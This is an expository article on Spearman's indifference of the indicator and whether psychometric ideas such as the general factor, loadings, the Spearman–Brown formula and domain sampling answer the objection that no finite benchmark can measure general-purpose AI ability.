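# Spearman's indifference of the indicator and the measurement of open-ended AI ability

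## Unbounded task spaces and the reply from general ability

The indifference of the indicator is a principle from the study of human intelligence, named by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) held that any mental test estimates a person's general ability as well as any other test that correlates with that ability equally strongly. An indicator is any test or item that an examiner uses as a sign of an ability nobody can observe directly. The principle bears on a current problem in artificial intelligence. Many researchers hold that no fixed set of tests can measure the ability of large language models (programs trained on huge bodies of text that respond to requests in ordinary language), since people can ask them to do almost anything. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, suggests a reply based on Spearman's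 principle. If abilities correlate across test takers, an evaluator can use almost any varied set of questions to measure what those abilities share, without covering the whole range of tasks.

### The objection from unbounded task spaces

A system's task space is the set of all tasks someone might ask it to do. A chess program has a small one, but the task space of a general-purpose system is unbounded, meaning nobody can list all its tasks and new kinds keep appearing. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mathematical proof in the style of a Shakespeare play, which ChatGPT could attempt but no test designer would have thought to include. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems developers use to score their models, are finite. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, some of them medical, but Wang and colleagues still consider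 it insufficient for judging a system meant to act as a general medical assistant.

The best-known statement of the objection is *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, and finally opens a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside. The paper criticises the field's use of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks, as measures of general progress. GLUE's designers started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, rejected those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement, and kept eight or nine. Raji and colleagues called such collections samples of convenience and argued that enlarging them would not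 help, because a larger collection would still not contain everything.

The argument does not depend on those two benchmarks, which models have long since outgrown. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) extended it to averages and indices, arguing that narrow benchmarks cannot characterize broader capabilities "even when aggregated". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) states that a fixed benchmark cannot represent the full distribution of ways people use a language model. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as a stand-in for testing on every input, which is impossible, and adds that a small change in the choice of tasks can change how the compared methods rank.

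Finiteness alone is a weak ground for complaint. A pollster who questions a thousand voters learns a good deal about millions, because the pollster can draw names at random from a register. Nobody has a register of tasks, and nobody has settled how much each task should count. The second lack matters as much as the first, and the formula for average performance makes it plain. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average performance of a system π over a set of tasks M as

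Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where the sum runs over the tasks μ in M, R(π, μ) is the system's result on task μ, E is the expected value, and p(μ) is the probability, or weight, of that task. Until someone supplies p, the average has no value.

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) compare two agents on two tasks. One scores 1.0 on task I and 0 on task II, while the other scores 0.5 on both. The agents tie if the tasks are weighted equally. The specialist leads by 0.6 to 0.5 if task I carries 60 per cent of the weight, and trails by 0.4 to 0.5 if it carries 40 per cent. Barack and Jaegle conclude that there is no "general task" on which anyone could be tested, because a test suite and its weights define another particular task, which is to score well on that suite. Barack and Jaegle apply this conclusion to human intelligence tests as well as to AI.

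*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a formal version, in which a claim that a system is general has no truth value until someone specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system no longer count as general, if the change adds tasks that the system fails. When the change is measured by the amount of probability moved, however, a small change can disqualify only a system that was already close to the pass mark. If scores lie between 0 and 1, for example, moving 1% of the probability changes the average score by at most 0.01.

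The extreme case is the no-free-lunch theorems, which some people have read as proof that comparing methods in general is futile. The theorems show that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, under certain symmetric distributions. Hernández-Orallo replies that real tasks do not come from such distributions. Physical processes and living creatures generate them, so patterned problems are more likely than random ones. That seems right, and it supports the idea that one system can be better than another in general, but it does not determine how much weight each task should get.

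Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats this as a problem of inference, using an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green. It also fits the hypothesis that an emerald is green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Test scores can likewise fit more than one hypothesis. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general capability, or it may do well only on familiar formats, material that overlaps with its training data, or short questions that require no tools or interaction with a user. These hypotheses predict the same results on the tests already given but different results on other tasks. Adding a fifth domain in the same format would not help distinguish them. Reynolds recommends that evaluators vary the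 suspect conditions or sample the tasks they care about.

Reynolds does concede that correlation between scores in different domains is stronger evidence than a count of domains, even if it does not establish unrestricted reach. The psychometric reply starts from that correlation.

### Correlation, general factor, loading and specific variance

Suppose that five test takers, who might be people or AI models, sit three tests. The scores are invented.

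| Test taker | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Map reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 42 | 40 | 36.7 |
| B | 54 | 40 | 36 | 43.3 |
| C | 50 | 44 | 62 | 52.0 |
| D | 46 | 54 | 48 | 49.3 |
| E | 72 | 70 | 64 | 68.7 |

A correlation across test takers is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much people who score high on one test also tend to score high on another. It is 1 if the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Here arithmetic and vocabulary correlate at 0.71, arithmetic and map reading at 0.60, and vocabulary and map reading at 0.67. All three are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold.

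A general factor summarizes that pattern. It is an unobserved quantity with one value for each test taker. Statisticians infer it from the correlations, and it accounts for as much as possible of what the tests have in common. The general factor of human test scores is called g, and its counterpart in the benchmark scores of AI models is called the general capability factor.

The loading of a test is its correlation with the general factor. In the example, the loadings are 0.80 for arithmetic, 0.89 for vocabulary and 0.75 for map reading. When a single factor accounts for all the correlations, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so readers can check these figures: 0.80 × 0.89 is 0.71, 0.80 × 0.75 is 0.60, and 0.89 × 0.75 is 0.67. The square of a loading gives the share of the differences in test scores that the factor accounts for, which is 64 per cent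 for arithmetic. The remaining 36 per cent is the specific variance of arithmetic, which comes from influences on arithmetic alone and from luck on the day. The specific variance is about 20 per cent for vocabulary and 44 per cent for map reading.

The last column of the table is a composite, a weighted sum of the scores on a battery of tests, here with equal weights. It tracks the general factor only approximately. Each test score combines a hidden general level, which rises in equal steps from A to E, with a part specific to that test. The average places C above D, even though D has the higher general level, because C is unusually good at reading maps and three tests are too few for the specific parts to cancel out.

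All of these quantities describe differences between test takers, not what goes on inside any one of them or how well anyone does in absolute terms. If all five test takers took a course and each gained 20 points in map reading, every correlation and loading would stay the same. If they all took a fourth test, in a language none of them had seen, and all scored zero, that test would have no variance. It therefore couldn't correlate with anything, and no general factor could reflect that all five lack the skill. A loading can also change when different people take the tests. For example, a map-reading test that distinguishes well between schoolchildren may not distinguish between professional surveyors at all.

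### The reply in four premises

With these terms in hand, the reply to the unbounded-task objection runs as follows.

1. Scores on different tasks correlate positively across test takers.
2. The correlation extends to tasks that nobody has sampled.
3. A diverse sample of items therefore measures the factor that the tasks share, whichever items it happens to contain.
4. That shared factor is what the evaluator wants to know.

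An evaluator who accepts all four premises therefore does not need to cover the task space, or even to list the tasks in it.

The problem of choosing weights also shrinks when abilities go together. In the table, doubling the weight of any one of the three tests leaves E first, B fourth and A last, and at most makes C and D change places. Barack and Jaegle's two agents, by contrast, changed places with every shift in the weights because the one that was better at task I was worse at task II. Their scores correlate at −1, and when abilities trade off like this, the weights can decide the whole ranking. The strength of the objection that no agreed weighting exists therefore depends on how abilities correlate, which is an empirical matter.

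For humans, premise 1 is about as secure as anything in psychology. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* counts the positive manifold among the best-established and most replicated findings, while noting that psychologists still argue over what g is. The reply depends on the correlations but not on any particular explanation of them, at least until someone asks whether they will persist.

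That question arises for premise 2, on which most of the argument depends. The objector denies that one can reason from sampled tasks to unsampled ones, and premise 2 requires that inference. The inference concerns correlations rather than the scores a naive user of benchmarks relies on, but Reynolds's rival hypotheses still apply to it. If every test in a battery consists of short written questions, the scores may correlate because of the format, and the correlation may not hold for tasks that last a week or involve other people.

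Still, premise 2 is weaker than the inference it replaces. A defender need only predict that those who did better on the old tasks will tend to do better on a new one, not how well anyone will do. Every new kind of task can test this prediction. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* reports strong evidence that every cognitive task loads on g to some extent, and mentions experts who infer that any task in life that takes mental work is an intelligence test. The article applies this idea to creativity tests, whose designers meant them to measure something other than intelligence. Because their content is plainly cognitive, these tests should measure g at least in part if Spearman was right. An AI evaluator could run the same kind of test with a task unlike any in existing benchmarks.

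Given the first two premises, premise 3 is a matter of statistics. Each item reflects the shared factor plus something peculiar to itself, and over many unlike items the peculiar parts tend to cancel while the shared part accumulates. The words "diverse" and "whichever" are in tension here, because a battery of fifty arithmetic tests would accumulate arithmetic skill along with the general factor. *Commenting on the “Great Debate”* disputes Spearman's principle on this ground, arguing that what a researcher puts into a factor analysis largely determines the result.

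Premise 4 concerns the evaluator's purpose, and no correlation can establish it. Someone choosing which of two models to offer to millions of users with unforeseeable requests may well want to measure the general factor, but a hospital that wants to know whether a model will misread its discharge letters needs a different measurement. Barack and Jaegle reject the premise outright. In their view, g measures a disposition to do well on intelligence tests in settings like a classroom, and any link from there to other tasks is empirical and never necessary. A defender can grant that the link is only empirical, because the reply is an empirical argument and requires only that the link be strong and hold up on new tasks.

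### Testing tasks and testing abilities

Hardly anyone makes this argument about AI under Spearman's name, but its parts appear separately in the work of researchers who want to change what evaluation focuses on.

Hernández-Orallo distinguished task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation before large language models existed. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does the job it was designed for, and it suits specialised systems. Ability-oriented evaluation treats results on exercises as signs of an ability that the system could bring to problems it has never met, and Hernández-Orallo thought that general systems require it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains why language models have led evaluators towards the ability-oriented approach. Each user cares about a few uses, but no evaluator can test them all, so evaluators need a score that is abstract enough to inform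 many uses and still practical to obtain.

Wang and colleagues come closest to the full reply. They begin with the objection that testing every potential task is impossible, and propose to measure constructs, which are unobserved properties, such as spatial reasoning, that underlie a range of behaviour. They would test a system on driving to find out whether it can drive a car, but would test its spatial reasoning to find out whether it can navigate a new environment, recognise a rotated shape and draw up plans for an engine. They add that if a system excelled in communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, one could confidently predict its performance as a medical assistant without testing it on specific medical tasks, even in branches of medicine that do not exist yet.

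That is a strong form of premise 2, and it has less support than the confidence suggests. The studies that Wang and colleagues cite for the predictive power of constructs show that cognitive ability and personality predict school grades, health and job satisfaction in people. They openly borrow from behavioural science the assumption that a small number of constructs also underlies the behaviour of AI systems. They also warn against applying human tests to AI systems uncritically. For instance, quick responses go with high ability in people, but smaller language models are typically faster than larger ones, and nobody takes their speed as a sign of greater ability.

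They differ from Spearman in expecting several constructs, where his principle concerns a single general one. They also differ in wanting test designers to write items for each construct with care, rather than assume that any item will do. The builders of single capability indices are closer to Spearman on the number of abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* merges 39 benchmarks into one score per model and finds that this one dimension fits the data well.

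Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, reject both stability, the idea that a fixed set of tasks can represent capability, and realism, the idea that an underlying ability explains performance. They keep generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a possibly infinite set of tasks with a probability distribution Q. They illustrate their argument with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who trains for two of the sports fails at the third, and the one who looks for a single "athletic intelligence" fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

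The story assumes that the sports make incompatible demands, but a table of correlations would be needed to show whether they do. The definition also brings back the original difficulty, because nobody has the weighting Q. Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing. Evaluators can judge whether a sample is diverse by looking at it, but to judge whether it is representative they must compare it with the whole set of tasks.

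Few people who want to test abilities would accept that coverage is unnecessary. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which shares authors with the paper by Wang and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), its method, ADeLe, rates any task on 18 dimensions of demand, such as attention and reasoning. It then builds a profile of each model from its results on rated tasks and uses the profile to predict success on tasks the model has never encountered. This is a serious attempt to generalize from a finite test to an unbounded task space. Yet the *ADELE technical blog* faults earlier studies of the structure of AI ability for relying on benchmarks that lack the coverage and diversity to represent the space of cognitive tasks. The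 coverage it calls for is of the demands that tasks make, which an evaluator could complete because there are only 18 dimensions.

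## The indifference of the indicator: Spearman's claim and its mathematics

Spearman stated the theorem near the end of a chapter on the universality of g. He presented it as a practical corollary of the chapter's result that g enters into every ability. One test will then do as well as another, "provided only that its correlation with g is equally high". On this condition, even ridiculous "stunts" would measure the same g as feats of logic or imagination. He added that one could build tests that looked grotesque but still correlated well with all the others.

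The theorem allows any content but sets a strict condition on loadings, which differ a great deal between tests. In his first data, from 1904, Spearman put the influence of g relative to the specific factor at 15 to 1 for talent in classics and at 1 to 4 for talent in music. Later experiments on touch, such as judging the thickness of wires and the weight of cartridges, gave an average correlation of 0.01 with other tests. An examiner who ranked people by how well they judged the weight of cartridges would learn almost nothing about g. An examiner also can't tell a test's loading from its content. The loading has to be calculated from correlations with other tests given to the same people, so an examiner can choose freely among indicators only after someone has studied a battery of tests.

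The intelligence tests of the 1920s came from confused and conflicting theories and looked very different from one another, yet they ranked people in much the same order. Spearman thought his theorem, the indifference of the indicator, fully explained this agreement.

The American psychologist Arthur Jensen restated the principle in *The g Factor* (1998) by distinguishing the construct, g, from its vehicles, the tests used to measure it. A vocabulary test and an abstract-figure puzzle are different vehicles, but an examiner can substitute one for the other if they load equally on g. Jensen's distinction also allows for a case that the 1927 version omits, in which practice raises someone's score on one vehicle without raising g.

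### Why Spearman refused to call a battery a sample

Although Spearman believed that any test will do, he rejected at length the idea that a battery of tests is a sample of a person's abilities. His reasons were much the same as those that critics of AI benchmarks now give. He argued that to take an average or a sample, one must first define the domain, make the cases comparable, count nothing twice and leave nothing out. He thought that no intelligence test met, or could meet, any of these requirements.

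His main example was a 15-subtest scale by the psychologist Robert Yerkes, which he considered one of the best available. One person's average was 6.5 if motor ability, perception, memory and imagination counted as part of intelligence, and 2.9 if they did not. The scale had three subtests each for judgment and memory but only one for imagination, in which the person spent three minutes making up sentences containing three given words. Spearman doubted that this revealed anything about a gift for poetry or for scientific hypotheses.

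Spearman made the same point with sport. A boy who is his school's champion at several running distances and at the high and broad jumps may still be hopeless at cricket, shooting or mountaineering, and nobody can decide whether the games that depend on a good eye count as one ability or a great many. Spearman saw no prospect of anyone calculating a "sports quotient". It would not help if a world court of psychologists decreed the list of abilities, because an arbitrary list would yield a number about as meaningful as the average of a man's height, grip and lung capacity.

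Raji and colleagues' complaint about samples of convenience and the problem of the missing weights in Hernández-Orallo's formula both appear here almost a century earlier. Spearman accepted both points but held that they did not affect the measurement of g.

He also pointed out an inconsistency in how the testers worked. When they built a scale, they tried out many tests and kept those that correlated best with the rest. This is indefensible as sampling, like a pollster who finds too many Easterners in a sample of Americans and responds by throwing out the few Westerners. But it makes good sense if the tester wants to measure whatever the tests have in common.

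In 1904, Spearman proposed taking a large number of very different tests almost at random and pooling the scores. He admitted that this "hotchpot" looked unscientific. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built their intelligence scale along these lines the following year, though they explained it as a measure of a child's general level. Spearman's explanation was that the specific factors roughly cancel in the pool. The examiner needs no list of abilities and no quotas, because the pooled score is not an estimate of an average. The method does require that g enters every test and that the specific factors are independent of one another. These assumptions about how abilities are related could be false.

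### Green's universes of activity

Spearman tested for g with an equation in four correlations. For any four tests a, b, p and q, he computed the tetrad difference

r(a,p) · r(b,q) − r(a,q) · r(b,p).

If a single factor accounts for all the correlations, both terms are the product of the same four loadings, and the difference is zero. In real data it will not be exactly zero, because the test takers are only a sample, so Spearman compared it with the size that chance alone would produce. The 54 tetrad differences that involved one test of logical inference had a median of 0.03, which matched the sampling error he expected.

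To claim that g was universal, Spearman needed to add to such successes a full account of what the mind can do, which he thought he had. According to his theory, all new thinking consists of three operations. The first is observing one's own experience. The second is grasping a relation between two ideas, as when someone notices that beer tastes a little like weak quinine. The third is producing a second idea from one idea and a relation, as when someone hears a note and imagines the note a fifth higher. Spearman sorted the possible relations into ten kinds, including likeness, space, time and causation, and searched the published research for g in each.

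Spearman found it in nearly every area that researchers had tested. But nobody had tested people's awareness of their own minds, apart from their sensations, and he thought existing tests were very poor at measuring the understanding of other people's thoughts and feelings. The evidence for touch was weak, as the cartridges show. When a set of correlations broke the pattern, he usually blamed a resemblance between two of the tests, or faulty procedure. He was probably often right, but allowing such exceptions makes his rule harder to refute than it first appears.

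Spearman quotes J. Green, whose objection comes closest to the modern one. Green observed that the tests of the day dealt with a universe common to everyone, but that perhaps one person in ten goes on to live in other "universes of activity", where new situations keep requiring new powers. Green thought this diversity made intelligence so difficult to test after the age of 14. The unbounded-task objection makes the same argument about tasks, that the tests cover what is common to everyone while the abilities that matter most develop elsewhere.

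Spearman answered that "no man ever enters into a new universe". He argued that experience supplies the raw material of all thought, that the three operations are the only ways of processing it, and that neither changes from one walk of life to another. The exceptional tenth may carry out the operations with more fineness and complexity, but that would mean they have more g, not a different kind of g. A short, complete list of operations therefore covers an endless range of activities. ADeLe relies on a similar idea when it describes every task by 18 kinds of demand.

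Spearman also offered some evidence. The most eminent man he had ever tested easily outscored everyone else, and the American psychologist Lewis Terman had found that the fathers and grandfathers of children with extraordinary test scores were unusually often senators, bank presidents, bishops and the like. This evidence is weak, because one eminent man proves little and the child of a bank president has advantages besides g.

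The theoretical part of the answer also has a gap. Even if all thinking consists of a few operations, it does not follow that people who perform them well on one kind of material also perform them well on another. Every book in English uses the same 26 letters, yet a good reader of novels may not understand a treatise on tax law. Spearman's three operations also leave out recalling what one has already learned, and he reported that g was almost completely independent of memory. By his own account, then, what a ship's pilot has learned over twenty years on one river belongs mostly to the specific factor. So the theory gives some reason to expect that g enters every activity, but no reason to expect a high loading, and the proviso concerns the size of the loading.

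### How the specific parts cancel

The claim that pooling leaves g behind can be made exact. Let every test score have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across test takers, and let every test have the same loading L. The score on test i is then

Xᵢ = L·g + √(1 − L²)·sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the part specific to that test. Both g and the specific parts have a variance of 1, and none of them correlates with any other. The equation in Spearman's appendix is the same, except that each test has its own loading.

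Now add up k tests:

X₁ + … + X_k = kL·g + √(1 − L²)·(s₁ + … + s_k).

The general part contributes k²L² to the variance of the total, because the same g enters k times over and its contributions all point the same way. The specific parts contribute only k(1 − L²), because they are independent and partly offset one another. Doubling the number of tests quadruples the first quantity and merely doubles the second. The correlation of the total with g is

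kL / √(k²L² + k(1 − L²)) = √( kL² / (1 + (k − 1)L²) ).

For two separate batteries of k tests each, the covariance of the totals is k²L², since they have only g in common. Dividing by the variance of a total gives their correlation:

kL² / (1 + (k − 1)L²).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. The textbook chapter *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* presents it as the standard way to calculate how much more consistent a test becomes as it gets longer. In this case, L² replaces the correlation between any two of the tests.

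With a loading of 0.6 and ten tests in each battery, the two batteries correlate at 3.6/4.24 = 0.85, and each correlates with g at the square root of that, 0.92. With twenty-five tests, these correlations rise to 0.93 and 0.97. The next table shows how the results depend on the loading. Each cell gives the battery's correlation with g, followed by its correlation with another battery of the same kind.

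| Tests in each battery | Loading 0.3 | Loading 0.6 | Loading 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 / 0.09 | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.80 / 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| 25 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.99 |

A battery can therefore make up for weak indicators by including more of them. Fifty-seven tests with a loading of 0.3 measure g as well as ten tests with a loading of 0.6. This relaxes the proviso considerably for a battery, as long as the tests' specific parts really are independent.

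The formulas also show how many tests a precise measurement takes. Spearman reported that the test series of his day usually correlated with one another at about 0.70 to 0.80, and wrote that testers could and should raise the figure to at least 0.99. If every test had a loading of 0.6, each series would need 176 tests to reach 0.99. He was scathing about testers who judged a person on a single measure. A test with a loading of 0.5 leaves an error 87 per cent as large as the error of a pure guess. Ten tests with a loading of 0.6 reduce this to 39 per cent and twenty-five to 26 per cent, which is good enough to compare groups but leaves a fair amount of doubt about an individual.

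Real tests do not have equal loadings. Spearman showed how to find the loadings from correlations alone. The loading of test a is √(r(a,b)·r(a,c)/r(b,c)), where b and c are any two other tests in the battery. He worked an example with Frederick Bonser's results from 757 schoolchildren. Controlled association correlated at 0.485 with mathematical judgment and at 0.397 with literary interpretation, and those two correlated with each other at 0.400, so the formula gives controlled association a loading of 0.69. Using all the correlations, he estimated loadings of 0.70 for mathematical judgment, 0.67 for controlled association, 0.61 for literary interpretation, 0.55 for selective judgment and 0.40 for spelling.

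Adding up these five scores from Bonser's tests gives a total that correlates with g at 0.85. Spearman derived the best possible weights, which are proportional to L/(1 − L²). Here they would count mathematical judgment almost three times as heavily as spelling, but they raise the correlation only to 0.87. Mosier (1943), in *On the reliability of a weighted composite*, reached a similar rule for making a composite as reliable as possible, in which a component's weight should rise with its correlations with the other components and fall with its error variance.

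### Wilks's theorem

Weights matter this little in other sets of tests besides Bonser's, for a reason that has nothing to do with g. The American statistician Samuel Wilks published the general result in 1938 in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*. If two composites use different positive weights on the same set of variables, and those variables all correlate positively, the correlation between the composites will ordinarily approach 1 as the number of variables grows.

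Suppose two evaluators score people on the same ten tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.36. One evaluator gives the first five tests three times the weight of the last five, and the other does the reverse. Their composite scores correlate at 0.93. With fifty tests split and weighted the same way, the correlation is 0.98.

This happens because the variance of a sum includes the tests' covariances as well as their variances, and the number of covariances grows faster. Ten tests contribute ten variances and ninety covariances, one for each ordered pair. Fifty tests contribute fifty variances and 2,450 covariances. The evaluators' disagreement about particular tests shows up in the variances, which are soon outweighed by the covariances that both composites share. If the tests were uncorrelated, the covariances would be zero, and the two composites would correlate at 0.60 however many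 tests were added. Barack and Jaegle's two agents, whose ranking depended entirely on the weights, are a specific case of this.

The calculation uses the correlation of 0.36 without assuming a general ability, and its result would be the same whatever produced that correlation. One ability might contribute to all the tests, each test might draw on many small elements that overlap with those of the others, or the skills might have helped one another develop. With enough positively correlated tests, two broad composites will agree almost perfectly under any of these explanations, so their agreement is not evidence of a common cause.

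Showing that g is not a real thing in the head would not refute the arithmetic, and an evaluator can rely on the indifference of the indicator without believing that g is real in that sense. Spearman's own definition is consistent with this. He called g "primarily not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude", and compared the definition to betting on a playing card by pointing to its back. He went on to suggest that g measures a kind of mental energy, but he presented this as a hypothesis and allowed that g could turn out to be a mathematical function of a great many elements distributed by chance.

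*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) takes a strong view of how far Wilks's result goes in practice. It argues that when an organisation picks people from the top of a list, the choice of weights is irrelevant because the rank order stays almost constant. This seems overstated for small batteries. If scores are normally distributed and the scores from two weightings correlate at 0.93, about 12 in every 100 pairs of candidates change places when one weighting replaces the other, and two close rivals may well be one of those pairs.

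Adding more tests removes the effect of different weights only if the weights are unrelated to any clusters among the tests. Suppose the tests fall into two clusters, with correlations of 0.6 inside each cluster and 0.2 between them. One evaluator gives triple weight to the first cluster, and another gives triple weight to the second. However many tests they add to each cluster, their composites will never correlate above 0.78. Rozeboom made the general point in 1979, noting that many authors had shown equal weights to be nearly as good as the best ones for idealized sets of items, but that it was unclear what happened when the items had a more complex structure.

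Wilks's theorem concerns one set of variables weighted in two ways, and the reply to the unbounded-task objection needs something more. It needs two batteries with no tests in common to agree. When both batteries are large, the correlation between their totals approaches

(average correlation between the batteries) / √(average correlation within the first × average correlation within the second).

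If the tests correlate at 0.5 within each battery but only at 0.3 across them, the battery totals cannot correlate above 0.6, however many tests there are. For that limit to reach 1, tests must correlate as strongly across batteries as within them. This condition is the second premise of the reply, expressed in numbers.

### One new task

Even if an examiner learned everyone's g exactly, g would account for only 36 per cent of the variance in performance on a new task with a loading of 0.6. If scores follow the normal curve, the person with more g will do better on the task in about 70 out of 100 randomly chosen pairs of people, compared with 50 by chance. More tests of g cannot improve this prediction, because the remaining 64 per cent of the variance is specific to the task.

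Spearman's appendix reports experiments by Constance Davey in which a test of inference correlated at an average of 0.353 with six other tests, which correlated with one another at an average of 0.445. By Spearman's formula, a pool of three such tests correlates with the inference test at 0.44, compared with 0.35 for a single test. If Davey had kept adding similar tests, the correlation would have levelled off at 0.53, leaving 72 per cent of the variance in inference scores unexplained.

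A battery of tests predicts the average of many tasks much better than it predicts a single task. Ten tests, each with a loading of 0.6, together correlate at only 0.55 with one new task of the same loading, but at 0.91 with the average of a hundred such tasks, because the specific parts average out in the target as well as in the battery. A general score is therefore much more useful to an evaluator who cares about average performance across future requests than to one who has a particular job in mind.

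### Domain sampling and its register

After the Second World War, psychometricians revived the idea that Spearman had ridiculed and gave it a sound theoretical basis. In domain-sampling theory, a test is a random sample from a large domain of possible items, and the quantity of interest is the score a person would get on the whole domain. *Educational Measurement* (2026) quotes the American psychometrician Lee Cronbach's recollection that there was "virtually no attention" to the distinction between sample and population before 1951. Psychologists did not generally write about sampling items as well as people until after 1955, when Frederic Lord described "random parallel tests", which are made up of separate random draws from the same stock of items.

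Vocabulary is the example in *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*. One could define a person's vocabulary as the number of words he or she recognises in an unabridged dictionary, but such a dictionary can have more than 500,000 entries and nobody will sit through them all. So the examiner draws k words at random. If r is the average correlation between items, the score on the sample correlates with the score on a very large domain at

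√( kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) ).

This is the formula for a battery's correlation with g, with r in place of L² and the domain score in place of g. Even if r is only 0.1, a test of fifty words, one ten-thousandth of a 500,000-word dictionary, has a correlation of 0.92 with the score on the whole dictionary. Once the domain is large, the formula does not depend on its size, and in this sense a test need not cover its domain.

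Domain sampling also estimates an absolute level of performance, which g does not. A person who recognises 60 out of a hundred words drawn at random from a dictionary probably knows about 60 per cent of the words in it, give or take ten percentage points.

The examiner can do this because the dictionary is a sampling frame, a list of every member of the domain from which each can be drawn with a known probability. No such list exists for most abilities. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, examined what testers assume when they proceed as though one did. They assume that an infinite number of items of a given kind could be written, and that the items they have written represent the rest. Sometimes the supply is plainly finite. A test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies can have only nine questions, though McDonald allows that Haydn's 104 symphonies may be enough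 to treat the supply as infinite.

Even when the supply of possible items is large, the items that get written are not a random sample of it. McDonald conjectured that testers usually write their best items first, and that later items tend to be weaker, belong less clearly to the domain, and start to form smaller groups of their own. If that is right, the unwritten items differ systematically from the written ones, and a formula that treats the two as interchangeable will give too optimistic a result.

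McDonald nevertheless considered the domain a reasonable and essential foundation for measurement, and recommended a coefficient called omega that asks for less. For a simple total, omega is

(sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of specific variances),

and it equals the squared correlation between the total and the score on the whole domain. Bonser's five tests have an omega of 0.73, the square of the 0.85 found earlier. An examiner can compute omega without assuming that the loadings are equal or that the items in hand are representative, and can check whether a single factor fits those items. The examiner must still assume that the same factor runs through the rest of the domain. In practice, then, domain sampling without a register comes back to Spearman's position, with a claim about how untested items relate to tested ones standing in for the random draw.

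To put numbers on the earlier worry about a shared format, suppose each of 25 tests has a loading of 0.6 on g and 0.4 on a knack for short written questions, the format they all use. The battery will correlate with g at only 0.82, and adding more tests in this format cannot raise that correlation above 0.83. Yet the battery will correlate at 0.96 with a second battery in the same format, which looks like strong support for the indifference of the indicator. Its correlation with a single new task in the same format will be 0.71, but with a task that has the same loading on g and no short written questions, the correlation falls to 0.49. The formulas can account for the knack once somebody knows it exists, but scores from this one format cannot reveal it.

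Spearman describes teachers making this mistake without using tests. At one of the best schools in England, a boy did far better on the tests than his teachers' opinion of him suggested. When asked to look into it, almost all the masters said he lacked intelligence. A week later the headmaster wrote again that the boy was deaf and relied largely on lip-reading. Asking another twenty masters would not have corrected the estimate, because his deafness would have affected their impressions in the same way.

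## How diverse a test battery must be

The masters' mistake was discovered because the school also had another kind of evidence, the boy's test results. A battery needs variety for the same reason. According to premise 3, any diverse sample of items measures the common factor. Psychologists have checked this by giving the same people several batteries by different designers.

### One g from three batteries

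The best-known check is *Just one g* (2004), by Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues. They used data from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which began in 1979. In an Edinburgh dissertation on the same data, *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (2010), Major counts 433 people: 127 pairs of twins, two sets of triplets, 116 spouses of twins and 57 other relatives. The participants took the tests in blocks of 60 to 90 minutes over six days.

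The three batteries had different purposes. The Comprehensive Ability Battery, which supplied 14 tests, is designed to measure separate abilities with one short test each, such as spelling, anagrams or mechanical principles. The Hawaii Battery, with 17 tests, comes from a study of family resemblance and includes many spatial puzzles and tasks such as thinking of new uses for an object. The 11 tests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale include general knowledge, mental arithmetic and copying designs with blocks.

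Johnson and colleagues fitted a two-level model to each battery rather than simply adding up the scores. At the lower level, tests that resemble one another share a factor, such as verbal or spatial ability. These factors correlate, and g is the second-order factor that accounts for their correlations. Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009) report in *The dependability of general-factor loadings* that the three g factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

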